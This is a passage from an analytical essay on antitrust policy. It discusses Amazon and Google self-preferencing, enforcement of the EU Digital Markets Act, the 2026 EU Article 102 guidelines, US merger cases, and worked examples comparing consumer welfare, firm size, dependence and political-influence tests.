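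Waldfogel warns that this kind of comparison may not prove bias, because a platform's products may have good qualities that researchers cannot observe. Amazon's lamps might break less often, for example. But he also found that Amazon's advantage shrank from about 30 positions to about 20 shortly after the EU designated it a gatekeeper in September 2023. The quality of its products is unlikely to have changed that quickly, which suggests that Amazon had been favoring them, though it may instead have demoted good products to please regulators. The FTC sued Amazon in the same month, and MLex's *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says* describes the change as affecting its global platform, so it is hard to know which regulator prompted it.

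The evidence on whether Amazon favors its own products is mixed. An analysis of three Amazon marketplaces measured each product's visibility across the whole site, rather than its position in particular searches, and found almost no self-preferencing. It seems fairly clear that Amazon's products have ranked well in searches, but less clear how much of this was due to bias.

Part of the difficulty is defining an unbiased ranking. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) call a ranking biased if no weighting of benefits to sellers and buyers would make it the best achievable. Suppose one ranking gives buyers a surplus of 100 and sellers 50, and another gives buyers 90 and sellers 70. Each is best under some weighting, so neither is biased. A ranking that gives buyers 85 and sellers 50 is biased, because the first ranking would help buyers without hurting sellers.

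This is a sensible test for waste, and a consumer welfare advocate could mostly accept it, but it does not measure structural control. If a marketplace switched from the first unbiased ranking to the second, buyers would lose 10 and sellers would gain 20, and the marketplace could switch back at any time without failing the test.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act limits the rules that the largest platforms can set. It applies to gatekeepers, companies whose services are important gateways between businesses and their customers. By April 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law, had designated seven companies and 23 of their services, according to *EU-Digitalgesetz ist kein Selbstläufer*, an article by netzpolitik.org. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above similar ones from other companies and must let app developers tell customers about cheaper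 offers elsewhere. The Commission does not have to prove that a violation raised prices.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) grew partly out of frustration with ordinary antitrust cases. The European Commission opened a case against Google in 2010 for favoring its own services in search results, and took until 2017 to impose a fine of €2.42 billion (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*). The DMA's main obligations took effect on March 7, 2024, and the Commission began investigating Google again less than three weeks later.

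On July 23, 2026, the European Commission decided that Google Search favored Google's own services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games (*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026*, 2026). It fined Google €460 million for this and another €430 million for restricting app developers who wanted to direct customers to offers outside Google's app store. IT-Online's *Google hit with $1bn fine in Europe* (2026) explains that Google may charge developers for helping them find a new customer, but that its fees were too high and lasted too long.

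Twenty-eight months is faster than the seven years the earlier case took to produce a fine, but it is still a long time for a hotel booking site that is losing customers. The fine for search was only 0.13 percent of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, according to Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026). The threat of further penalties may matter more, because the Commission could charge Google up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover if it did not comply within 60 days. The deadline passed in September, and in October SMARTmania's *Google tvrdí, že kvůli požadavkům Bruselu musí z hledání odstranit ceny hotelů* reported that the two sides were still discussing what Google would change.

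The rest of the record is mixed. PocketGamer.biz's *EU's Digital Markets Act has "not yet reached its full potential"* reports that by April 2026 the Commission had opened seven proceedings for violations and fined Apple and Meta. New app stores had opened on devices that previously did not allow them, and smaller browsers had gained users from screens that ask people to choose a browser. But the European consumer organization BEUC concludes in *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) that gatekeepers probably still break the law far too often. Google has also asked the EU's General Court to annul orders to share search data and open Android to competing AI assistants, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

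The economist Aline Blankertz told netzpolitik.org that the DMA only slows the growth of the platforms' power, by preventing some abuses. That seems a fair description of the ban on self-preferencing, which restricts how Google treats booking sites but leaves them dependent on Google to reach travelers.

The Commission considered dependence more directly when it looked at cloud computing, in which businesses rent computing power. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be gatekeepers, even though neither meets the law's numerical thresholds, which are mostly based on user numbers. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission cited lock-in and the high cost of switching. A company that has built its software around one cloud provider may have to rewrite much of it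 to leave, so it can depend heavily on that provider even if the provider has few customers.

Amazon answers that its cloud customers have more choice and lower prices than ever, and that designation could discourage investment, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*. New customers may have plenty of choice while existing ones find it hard to switch, so the claim about choice does not fully answer the Commission. In late November, people with knowledge of the case expected a final decision within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. If the Commission designates the companies, they will have six months to comply.

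### Power that a company does not use

Emerson thought that power exists even when nobody is making demands, but he was describing relationships and did not claim that unused power wrongs anyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit does, arguing in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person suffers domination when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her choices, whether or not they use it. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because he lives as he likes only with the master's permission and may have to flatter him to keep it.

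This may not apply to a marketplace, which can stop dealing with a seller but cannot order her about. Pettit would reply that exploiting someone's urgent need can also be interference, and he gives the example of a pharmacist who will sell a patient the medicine she urgently needs only at an extortionate price. A seller who would lose 40 percent of her income is in less trouble than the patient, but she might still feel she has to accept whatever terms the marketplace sets.

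Suppose the musicians' marketplace charges the accordion seller $10 a week, ranks products by what buyers want, and never suspends anyone without a good reason, but its terms allow it to change all of this tomorrow. It also offers her a contract for $12 a week that requires a year's notice of any fee increase and lets her appeal a suspension to an independent arbitrator. Someone who considers only how the marketplace behaves today would choose the $10 contract, but Pettit would say that only the $12 contract reduces her domination.

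An ordinary calculation of risk could also favor the more expensive contract. If there were a 5 percent chance that new owners would raise the fee from $10 to $80, the expected cost would be 5 percent of $70, or $3.50 a week, which is more than the extra $2. The disagreement is about cases where the chance is close to zero. The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could dominate a nearby village but wants only to be left alone. He thinks the villagers are hardly less free than they would be without the giant, because the giant is so unlikely to interfere.

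Kramer seems right about the giant, but companies are rarely that predictable. They can change owners, their managers come under pressure to raise profits, and an outside seller cannot easily estimate the risk. She may also change her behavior now, for example by not criticizing the marketplace in public. Emerson noted that people sometimes adjust their values so that a powerful person's demands hurt less. This makes the relationship more comfortable but no more equal. A survey that found sellers satisfied would therefore not show whether they were free to complain.

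Pettit's view is most useful for choosing remedies. A town may depend completely on one water company, but if a public regulator sets the rates and hears complaints, the company cannot do as it likes. The accordion seller would be safer with either a good alternative or an enforceable right to notice and appeal. That right would leave her dependence at $80, so a measure of dependence alone would not show the improvement.

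### Specialization, contracts and prices

Much dependence comes from efficient specialization. Suppose a supplier can buy a general-purpose machine and earn $60 a day, or buy one designed for a particular carmaker and earn $100. The special machine would earn only $20 a day from anyone else. If she buys it, $80 of her daily earnings depend on the carmaker, but she earns $40 a day more than she would with the general-purpose machine, so a law that forbade her dependence would make her poorer.

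The same example gives a reason to protect dependent firms. If the supplier expects the carmaker to take most of the $80 once she has bought the specialized machine, she will buy the general-purpose one, and both may lose. Economists call this the hold-up problem, an idea Oliver Williamson did much to develop. A law against abusing dependence can make specialization safer, so it makes sense for such laws to prohibit only the abuse.

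Critics of such laws reply that the supplier can protect herself with a contract. She can still walk away before she buys the special machine, so she can insist on a guaranteed price for ten years. This argument is strong when both companies have lawyers and can foresee what might go wrong. It is weaker for a small seller on a marketplace, who must accept standard terms that the marketplace can revise. It would also be hard to write a contract that specifies how a ranking algorithm should treat her next year. Even with such a contract, she might hesitate to sue a company that provides most of her income. In the Apple case, the resellers' contracts were part of the reason they could not switch.

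Sellers could bargain together for better contracts. Emerson listed this among the ways to correct a power imbalance, since a stronger party has less power if the people it depends on act as a group and leave it no alternative. But sellers who jointly refuse to deal with a marketplace may violate the Sherman Act. A defender of the consumer welfare standard would add that sellers who can bargain together over fees may also agree on the prices they charge shoppers.

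Protecting sellers can raise prices even without such an agreement. If a large retailer pushes a supplier's price down from $10 to $8 and cuts its own price by $1, a law that restores the $10 price will probably cost shoppers that dollar. Other protections would help shoppers or make no difference to them. A ban on the $8 fee for each accordion part would lower the price from $19 to $15, while a ban on the flat $80 fee would leave it at $15. The objection is therefore strong when a powerful buyer passes on its savings, but weak when a platform adds to its sellers' costs.

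Shoppers can also lose when a service gets worse. Google says the DMA forces it to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants from its search results. Without them, travelers would have to click through to several sites to compare prices. Google has an interest in blaming the law, and the Commission has warned that gatekeepers may make their services inconvenient on purpose. Google does not have to make the change outside Europe, so comparing what European and American travelers pay for the same rooms afterward would help show its effect on prices.

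## Legal tests that count more than consumer welfare

A judge can act on a broader idea of harmful power only if the law specifies what a plaintiff has to prove. Suppose a manufacturer with 60 percent of the market for house paint offers shops a 10 percent rebate if they stock no other brand. Most shops accept, and the price of a can falls from $20 to $19. A smaller manufacturer loses so many shops that it may have to close. Under the consumer welfare standard, a plaintiff would have to show that the rebate is likely to leave buyers worse off, perhaps because a can will cost $22 once the smaller manufacturer has gone. Under the tests in this table, the plaintiff would have to prove something else.

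| Test | What the plaintiff must prove | What the defendant may answer | What the court no longer weighs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection of competition | The conduct suppresses competition | The conduct is a normal way of competing | How far prices or output will change |
| Limit on size or structure | The firm is over the limit, or in a business the law closes to it | The plaintiff measured the firm or its market wrongly | Prices, cost savings and how the firm grew |
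| Several goals weighed together | Harm to at least one of the goals | A bigger gain for another goal | Nothing, but low prices lose their priority |
| EU guidelines | A dominant firm departed from competition on the merits in a way that could exclude rivals | The conduct was necessary, or its benefits outweigh the harm | Direct harm to consumers, unless the firm claims that they benefit |

### Wu's protection of competition test

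In his 2018 essay *After Consumer Welfare, Now What?*, Tim Wu argues that courts should protect the competitive process, because he thinks they are better at that than at maximizing something as abstract as welfare. His test takes its wording from Louis Brandeis, who asked in *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918) whether a restraint merely regulates competition and perhaps promotes it, or "may suppress or even destroy competition".

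For the paint rebate, Wu's test would focus on the condition attached to the discount. Suppose a shop buys 1,000 cans a month at $10 each, and its customers insist on the leading brand for 700 of them. If the shop stocks only that brand, it gets the rebate and pays $9,000. If it buys the other 300 cans from the rival, it loses the rebate and pays $7,000 for the 700. To match the offer, the rival would have to supply its 300 cans for $2,000, or $6.67 each. If paint costs $8 a can to make, the rival cannot do that without losing money, even if it is just as efficient as the leading firm. It could, however, match an unconditional price of $9. Wu's test should allow that price cut even if the rival still went out of business, so the test need not bring back *Brown Shoe*.

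The manufacturer could answer that exclusivity has a legitimate purpose, such as making it worthwhile to train the shops' staff. Neither side would have to predict the price of paint in five years. The judge also would not consider the rival's workers or the manufacturer's influence in the legislature, so the test protects less than many neo-Brandeisians want.

Brandeis's wording gives little guidance, even in his own case. A Chicago grain exchange had forbidden its members to buy certain grain overnight at any price except the day's closing bid. The Court upheld the rule after considering its history, purpose and effects on the market, even though it seemed to suppress competition. The wording is even harder to apply to mergers, because every merger between competitors ends the competition between them. A court would need some further way to tell which mergers do enough damage to forbid.

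### Limits on size and structure

The effect of a limit on size is much easier to predict. If no firm could have more than half of a market, the paint manufacturer would be in violation whether or not it offered rebates. A structural rule could similarly forbid a marketplace to sell its own goods in competition with its sellers, even if it did not favor those goods.

The manufacturer could still dispute how its share was measured. It might argue that industrial coatings belong in the same market as house paint, which could lower its share from 60 percent to 45. But it could not defend itself by showing that it makes better paint. Moss (2026), who directs competition policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, criticizes such rules for this reason in *"Anti-Monopoly" Antitrust Enforcement*. She says that without an analysis of effects, courts would decide mechanically,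 based on whether a firm had crossed a threshold.

Congress is considering a few bills of this kind, including the Break Up Big Medicine Act and the Family Grocery and Farmer Relief Act, which covers meatpacking. Their supporters say they would reduce concentration and undo mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain. Moss thinks the thresholds are arbitrary, and worries that companies would have to sell important assets quickly to unsuitable buyers. She also expects such laws to discourage smaller firms from expanding. Any ceiling creates that danger for firms near it. If the limit were 50 percent of a market, a firm with 49 percent would have a reason not to cut its prices.

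American merger policy already uses market shares in a less rigid way. The 2023 merger guidelines presume harm if the merged firm would have more than 30 percent of a market, a figure from a 1963 Supreme Court case. They also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. If four firms have 20 percent each and two have 10 percent, the index is 4 × 400 + 2 × 100 = 1,800. If the two small firms merge, it rises to 2,000. The 2010 guidelines called a market highly concentrated only above 2,500, but Crane notes that the 2023 version lowered the threshold to 1,800. A merger must also raise the index by more than 100 to trigger the presumption, and this one raises it by 200.

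Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies would therefore presume that this merger is harmful. The two firms could reply that merging would let them compete properly with the other four, a defense that a true size limit would not allow. According to Moss, a draft of the guidelines contained presumptions that companies could not rebut, but the agencies dropped them after the public objected.

Share limits also miss some of the harms that led people to propose them. The accordion seller would lose $80 a week without a marketplace that has only 15 percent of its market, so a ceiling of 30 or 50 percent would not apply to that marketplace. A cap on employees or total revenue would cover a county's dominant employer more reliably, but it would also cover large companies in fiercely competitive industries.

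### Weighing several goals

Congress could instead give judges a list of goals, such as low prices, fair pay, independent local businesses and limits on political influence. A plaintiff would prove harm to one of them, and the company could defend itself by showing a benefit to another. This test comes closest to covering everything critics of the consumer welfare standard care about.

Under such a test, the verdict can depend on a number nobody has evidence for. Suppose a supermarket merger would save shoppers $10 million a year and close 40 independent shops. Two judges who agreed on every fact in the case could still reach opposite verdicts. A judge who thought each shop was worth $200,000 a year to its community would put the loss at $8 million and approve the merger, while one who thought each was worth $300,000 would put it at $12 million and block it.

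Ranking the goals would reduce this problem. Robert Pitofsky's proposal roughly does this, because political concerns would matter only when a company's economic claims were doubtful. But if the economic evidence for the supermarket merger were clear, the 40 shops would make no difference. Congress could also block any merger that damages even one of the goals, but very few mergers would be allowed, because most hurt somebody.

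In the current administration, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Omeed Assefi, who took over the Antitrust Division after Gail Slater left, say that merger reviews can consider national security and supply chain resilience alongside prices without abandoning traditional antitrust principles, according to *US antitrust need not sideline consumer welfare for industrial policy* (Fortes, 2026). Such goals could count in favor of a merger that keeps a domestic supplier in business, or against one that leaves the country with a single supplier. A neo-Brandeisian might accept this reasoning and substitute local ownership for national security. Unless Congress specifies which goals count, they are likely to change with each administration.

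### The European Union's guidelines

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits dominant firms from abusing their position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted on September 3, explain how the Commission will apply this prohibition to conduct that excludes rivals.

The Commission has to show that the firm is dominant. According to Mondaq, a website that publishes summaries by law firms, a sustained share of 50 percent or more may be enough evidence alone. Below 40 percent, dominance is generally unlikely, but the Commission can still find it if, for example, customers depend on the firm or competitors cannot expand. Mondaq's *EU Commission's Final Article 102 Guidelines On Unilateral Conduct* compares this exception to the French and German laws on abuse of dependence. The exception is probably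 narrower than those laws, because Dechert's *'Abuse Of Dominance' Guidelines Adopted* (2026) describes it as covering firms on which customers are generally dependent. The accordion seller's $80 would therefore not make the musicians' marketplace dominant if most of its other sellers could easily leave.

The Commission must then show that the conduct departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding rivals. Competition on the merits means normal competition based on performance, which brings lower prices or better products. Misleading a public authority to keep a competitor out of the market departs from it. Macfarlanes' *Presumptions Retained But Reframed* (2026) explains that the threat of exclusion must be more than hypothetical, and that conduct with insignificant effects is lawful. But the Commission need not show that any rival has left the market, and it does not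 always have to work out what the market would have looked like without the conduct. Under these guidelines, it could often win a case like the American one over Google's payments to Apple without proving that users would otherwise have chosen a rival search engine.

The guidelines set more specific rules for some practices. They include a presumption that exclusive dealing distorts competition, which would cover the paint rebate. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the rebate applied to few shops or would soon end. It could also submit a comparison of prices and costs, which the Commission would have to examine. The usual comparison tests whether an equally efficient competitor could survive. In the example, such a competitor would have to sell at $6.67 a can when its costs are $8, so this defense would fail. If customers insisted on the leading brand for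 only 200 of the 1,000 cans, the competitor could match the rebate by charging $8.75 for each of the other 800, more than its $8 cost, and the manufacturer would have a much better case.

Unlike a plaintiff under the American rule in *Brooke Group*, the European Commission can establish predatory pricing without proving that the dominant firm could recoup its losses. Lina Khan wanted American courts to drop that requirement for dominant platforms. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, of which $7 is for materials and labor that vary with output. Under the European test, a price below $7 is deemed predatory. If the price is between $7 and $10, the Commission must show that it was part of a plan to eliminate competition. A price above $10 is lawful.

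A firm can defend conduct that would otherwise be an abuse by showing that it was objectively necessary, or that it produced efficiencies that outweigh the harm. For the efficiency defense, it must prove that the gains are verifiable, that consumers benefit, that it could not have achieved the same gains without the conduct, and that effective competition will survive. So consumer welfare still matters, but the dominant firm has the burden of proving that consumers benefit. If nobody could tell whether the paint rebate would leave buyers better or worse off, an American plaintiff would probably lose under the consumer welfare standard, while in the EU the manufacturer would probably lose, provided the Commission had shown that the rebate could exclude its rival.

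The guidelines also allow some goals beyond consumer welfare, but mainly as defenses. Dechert reports that a firm can now cite investment, resilience and sustainability, and in some circumstances benefits outside the market in question. A company might defend a restriction because it reduces pollution, but the Commission could not condemn one merely because it increases pollution. The guidelines do not treat political influence as abuse. They also leave out exploitation, such as a flat fee that takes most of a seller's profit without excluding anyone, although Article 102 itself can cover such unfair terms.

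The European Commission still justifies all this partly by its effects on consumers. It says in a press release, *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026), that exclusion denies rivals a fair chance to compete, which weakens innovation and reduces consumers' choice. Most defenders of the consumer welfare standard would accept that argument. They are more likely to object that the Commission does not have to show in each case that excluding rivals harms consumers.

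Skadden's *New EU Dominance Guidelines Target Rebates, Self-Preferencing And Digital Platforms* (2026) makes roughly this objection. The law firm, which advises large companies, calls the guidelines a partial return to formalism and complains that they reduce the role of the equally efficient competitor test. That test has a weakness, because a newcomer with higher costs can still push prices down. Suppose a dominant firm could make a product for $8 and a newcomer for $9. The dominant firm might charge $12 without the newcomer, but it could not keep charging much more than $9 with the newcomer in the market. Under the guidelines, a less efficient rival may be worth protecting where an equally efficient one is practically impossible.

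Skadden's criticism would have applied better to the 2024 draft. Akman, Fumagalli and Motta (2025) asked the Commission to add safe harbors and clarify its presumptions, and the final version restored the safe harbor for firms with market shares below 40 percent. Mondaq's *The European Commission's Article 102 Guidelines* says that the Commission significantly softened the presumptions. The guidelines are new, and the EU's courts may not accept all of them. The Commission rewrote its old guidance partly because it had lost several important appeals.

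### American enforcement since 2021

American courts have not had a comparable chance to apply the neo-Brandeisians' broader tests, because the agencies mostly had to argue under existing precedents. Crane identifies five merger cases from the Biden years in which the agencies tried unusual theories, and he counts two successes and three failures.

| Case | The agency's theory | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
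| Illumina and Grail | A supplier could hold back rivals that were still developing their products | Accepted |
| Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster | Authors would receive smaller advances | Accepted |
| Kroger and Albertsons | Unionized grocery workers would have less bargaining power | Not proven, though the FTC won on harm to shoppers |
| Microsoft and Activision | Microsoft could keep *Call of Duty* from rival consoles | Rejected |
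| Meta and Within | Meta would otherwise have entered the market for virtual reality fitness apps | Rejected on the facts |

The Illumina case involved the kind of dependence that interests the neo-Brandeisians. Illumina makes DNA sequencing machines, and Grail was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Other companies developing similar tests needed Illumina's machines and feared that it would give them worse access after buying Grail. Illumina argued that no rival test was on the market yet, so there was no competition to harm. An appeals court disagreed because the rivals were already developing their tests. Since 1972, no American agency had won a litigated case against a merger between companies at different levels of a supply chain.

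The publishing case concerned authors who receive advances of at least $250,000, and the government did not claim that readers would be harmed. Crane contrasts this with the Kroger case, in which the FTC could not prove its claim about grocery workers. The comparison is awkward for a movement that wants to help ordinary workers. But the judge in the Kroger case tentatively accepted that union grocery labor could be a market, so the theory failed for lack of evidence. In the Microsoft case, however, the court rejected part of the FTC's legal argument and required proof that Microsoft would have both the ability and the incentive to withhold the game. The FTC had argued that either was enough.

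All five theories could fit a broad reading of consumer welfare that includes trading partners and future products. No plaintiff in these cases asked a judge to block a merger because it would create too large a company or too much political influence. The outcomes therefore do not show whether courts could apply a test based on size or political influence.

The FTC's ban on non-compete clauses was a bigger break with tradition. The judge who blocked it held that the agency lacked the authority to make such rules and that this one was arbitrary. Moss says the economic evidence supported a limited ban for low-wage and unskilled workers, which the FTC might have found easier to defend. The Justice Department also brought criminal cases against employers who had agreed to hold down wages or not to hire each other's workers. It lost three of these cases before juries, and a judge threw out another,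 but it obtained one guilty plea.

People who assess the overall record disagree partly because they measure different things. Crane counts eight wins and six losses in merger cases that reached a decision, a win rate of 57 percent, compared with 71 percent over the previous six years. Moss puts the Biden agencies' win rate at 63 percent and the Obama administration's at 80 percent. These differences mean little with so few cases. If one loss had been a win, Crane's figure would have been 64 percent. A win rate also depends on which cases an agency settles, and the Biden Justice Department preferred litigating to settling.

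Both critics think the agencies achieved something. Moss credits them with temporarily discouraging harmful mergers, and her figures show that companies abandoned deals at an unusually high rate. But she thinks the focus on technology diverted resources from food and health care, and that courts' rejections of unusual theories will make later enforcers more cautious. Crane blames limited budgets for much of the agencies' inability to challenge more mergers. The agencies made 47 requests for further information, the usual first step toward a challenge, in 2015 and again in 2022, although the number of mergers companies reported rose from 1,754 to 3,029.

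The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly advocacy group, gives a more favorable account in a fact sheet that appears in The Economic Populist's *One Year In*. It emphasizes how much the Trump administration kept, including the 2023 merger guidelines and the lawsuits against Apple, Visa and Amazon. The guidelines were still in use in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). But the FTC stopped defending the non-compete ban and dropped a case that accused Pepsi of favoring Walmart over smaller retailers. The fact sheet also reports that between January 2025 and February 2026 the FTC let companies complete nearly 500 mergers before the usual waiting period ended, compared with fewer than ten under Khan.

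The courts have limited which of Khan's policies later officials can keep. In February 2026 a federal judge struck down a Khan-era form that required merging companies to give the agencies much more information. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In U.S. Merger Enforcement* (2026) explains that the FTC could not name one past illegal merger that the form would have caught. Ferguson's FTC appealed, but the appeals court refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal.

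The views of Mark Meador, the Republican FTC commissioner, show how much the two camps now overlap. In *Antitrust for Digital Markets*, Meador (2026) says enforcement should focus on the welfare of consumers, by which he means all the people whose business a monopolist seeks. But he rejects the view, which he associates with Robert Bork and Herbert Hovenkamp, that courts should try to maximize efficiency or output. He thinks courts are not capable of this and should instead protect the process through which firms compete, asking whether a firm gained or kept its position by excluding rivals or colluding with them. In most cases this test would be hard to distinguish from Wu's. Meador does not propose a limit on size, however, and he sees nothing wrong with dominance won through better products or lower prices.

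### How much discretion judges have

Critics often call broad tests indeterminate, meaning that the same facts could support either verdict. The European guidelines offer some evidence for this. Lawyers have argued for years about what "competition on the merits" means, and *The European Commission's Article 102 Guidelines* says the question remains far from settled. It also points out that the guidelines often excuse the Commission from examining the two conditions separately, and suggests that the test may be more a framework than a real hurdle. Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abuse Of Dominance* likewise says the guidelines leave the Commission significant discretion.

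Supporters of broad tests reply that the consumer welfare standard has not constrained judges much either. Some of the best support for this comes from Moss, who wants to keep the standard. She says the Chicago School commandeered antitrust for almost forty years by focusing on short-term prices and readily accepting claims of savings, and that the Obama administration used the same standard to block a series of large mergers. She may be right that the Chicago School misread the standard, but a company trying to obey the law during those decades would have needed to know who was interpreting the standard as well as its wording. Even so, later prices can show which of two judges was right about the paint rebate, while nothing will show whether an independent shop was worth $200,000 a year or $300,000.

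The charge of indeterminacy applies to some broad tests much more than others. It is strongest against a list of goals with no ranking, and quite strong against Wu's test until courts have decided enough cases to show what the test means. It hardly applies to a size limit, though a size limit would condemn some firms that do no harm. It also doesn't apply much to the European presumption against exclusive dealing, since the paint manufacturer could easily have known that its rebate was risky.

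Legislators who care about several goals can still give judges a fairly narrow question. A speed limit serves safety, quiet and fuel economy, but a court asks only how fast the car was going. A ban on exclusivity rebates by dominant firms could protect shoppers, small manufacturers and shops that want a choice of suppliers, without requiring a judge to compare their interests. A strict ban would outlaw some harmless rebates. Letting firms justify individual rebates, as the EU does, would avoid some of those mistakes but make it harder for firms to know in advance which rebates were legal.

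## What each standard leaves unmeasured

A clear rule can still produce bad verdicts if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose four judges hear the same cases, and each uses a single measure with an arbitrary threshold:

- Price and output: condemn anything that makes buyers pay more, or get less, than they would under competition.
- Firm size: condemn any firm with more than $10 billion in annual revenue.
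- Dependence: condemn a firm if losing it would cost any trading partner more than half its income.
- Political influence: condemn any firm that spends more than $1 million a year on lobbying.

These three cases are hypothetical. An online platform with $30 billion in revenue has the lowest prices anywhere. Its sellers cannot take their reviews to another site, and it charges them a flat fee that takes most of their profit. It does not pay lobbyists because it can ask its sellers to write to legislators. In the second case, three hundred small moving companies, each with 0.25 percent of the market, agree to raise the price of a move from $1,000 to $1,300. In the third, a discount chain has $50 billion in revenue, low prices and no lobbyists, and its customers, suppliers and workers all have good alternatives.

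Two makers of bicycle locks merge. As in Williamson's trade-off, the cost of making a lock falls from $40 to $30, but the price rises from $40 to $50. The merged company also spends $2 million a year lobbying for bicycle lanes. In another case, a company with 40 employees makes a valve that every elevator manufacturer needs. It charges a fair price but refuses to supply one manufacturer whose owner once testified against the company. Other manufacturers build the elevators that this one can't, so buyers pay no more.

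| Case | Price and output | Firm size | Dependence | Political influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap platform with captive sellers | Allow | Condemn | Condemn | Allow |
| Cartel of small movers | Condemn | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Large discount chain | Allow | Condemn | Allow | Allow |
| Merger of lock makers | Condemn | Allow | Allow | Condemn |
| Small valve maker | Allow | Allow | Condemn | Allow |

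### Why the verdicts differ

A judge who applies the consumer welfare standard by looking at prices would allow a platform where shoppers pay less. Even if he read "consumer" broadly enough to include sellers, he could object only to the fee they are charged, not to their dependence on the platform. A judge who measures corporate influence only by spending would miss the letters that sellers write.

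Only the price judge stops the movers. A customer who loses one mover can call another, so she does not depend on any one of them, but nearly all of them charge $1,300. In *Market Power and Market Share in Antitrust Cases*, Hovenkamp (2026) explains that a group of firms can have market power that its members lack. A farmer who grows 0.01 percent of the tomatoes can cut her crop without affecting the price, but a cartel with 75 percent of the market can raise the price by producing less. The movers together also have 75 percent, and their competitors would need more trucks and crews to take their customers.

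The discount chain fails only the size test. *Antitrust Populism* (Hovenkamp, 2026) points out that the Supreme Court has repeatedly said "mere size" is not an offense, and that bigger firms often have lower costs and prices. Someone who favors size limits could answer that the chain may start lobbying later. That is possible, but this argument uses size as a proxy for future influence, and the judge would need some idea of how likely that influence is.

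Two judges condemn the lock merger, for unrelated reasons. The influence judge objects to the company's lobbying for bicycle lanes, which seems harmless because the lanes help cyclists whatever lock they use. The price judge has a better reason, the $10 price increase, but he could still be wrong. Suppose six million people used to buy a lock each year, and each of them owns an equal share of the merged company. Five million still buy one, so the company makes $100 million before paying its lobbyists. Each owner gets a dividend of about $16, which more than covers the extra $10 for a lock, so every buyer is better off despite the higher price. This exception should be rare, because few customers own the companies they buy from.

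The valve maker example shows the strength and weakness of measuring dependence. Only the dependence judge can act when the valve maker punishes a critic, though a judge who looked at market share instead of revenue might also notice the company, because it has the whole market for these valves. But suppose the valve is a recent invention, and a manufacturer that earned $1 million a year with older valves now earns $3 million. Losing the new valve would cost the manufacturer two thirds of its income, so the dependence judge would condemn the valve maker even though its valve tripled that income. The valve maker could pass the test by making its valve worse, because the manufacturer would then lose less without it.

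She could avoid this mistake by asking whether customers are worse off than they were before the valve existed. But then she might excuse the refusal to supply, since the manufacturer could go back to older valves and perhaps to its old earnings. In practice the manufacturer would probably earn less than before, because its competitors now have the better valve.

Combining the measures does not solve the problem. If one objection were enough for a conviction, all five would lose, including the harmless chain. Requiring two would let the movers' cartel escape. According to Hovenkamp's *Antitrust Structuralism and “No Fault” Monopoly* (2026), courts instead look at market structure to decide whether a practice could cause harm, and at conduct to decide whether it threatens to. They condemn plain price-fixing on conduct alone. This approach convicts the movers and clears the discount chain.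 But it still covers only the harms that the consumer welfare standard counts, so it does little for the platform's sellers.

### Adding dispersed power to the calculation

A judge who cares about both prices and dispersed power could instead combine them in a single measure of welfare. Martin (2018), in *Dispersion of Power as an Economic Goal of Antitrust Policy*, does this by adding a term to an ordinary market model that lowers people's welfare when the market has fewer firms than they would like. People's purchases do not reveal this preference, just as they do not reveal a wish to save a local shop.

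In Martin's example, 10,000 people each buy at most one unit of a product. Each firm has a large fixed cost, so without intervention the market has room for only four firms, and the price is 2,000. The government can make room for more by setting a minimum price, which attracts new firms until no firm makes a profit. Everyone would prefer six firms. If there are fewer, each person suffers a loss equivalent to 350 × (6 − m)², where m is the number of firms. The table gives his results per person.

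| Firms | Price | Consumer surplus | Loss from having too few firms | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2,000 | 3,200 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 2,764 | 2,618 | 350 | 2,268 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |

Five firms are best, even though everyone would like six, because a sixth would cost buyers more than it is worth to them. If people cared half as much about the number of firms, four would be best, with welfare of 2,500 against 2,443 for five. The result therefore depends on the figure of 350, which Martin chose for illustration. He thinks economists can work out the costs and benefits of pursuing a goal, but can't use economics to determine which goals people should have.

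More firms can also help people who care only about price. Martin notes that four firms might keep the price at the monopoly level without an explicit agreement, which would leave buyers a surplus of only 1,250 each. If six firms could not do this, buyers would be better off with six.

His approach answers the claim that dispersed power has no place in economics. He says it could also cover other preferences, such as those about businesses' political contributions. But this version counts only firms, so the market with 300 colluding movers would score well on dispersion.

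### Which mistakes last longer

Since judges will make some mistakes under any measure, they also need to know which mistakes do more damage. Easterbrook (1984), in *Limits of Antitrust*, argued that they should worry more about condemning good practices than about allowing bad ones. He reasoned that a mistaken condemnation becomes a precedent, so companies across the economy may have to give up a useful practice until a court overturns it. If a court mistakenly allows a monopoly, he argued, its high prices attract competitors, who eventually bring prices down.

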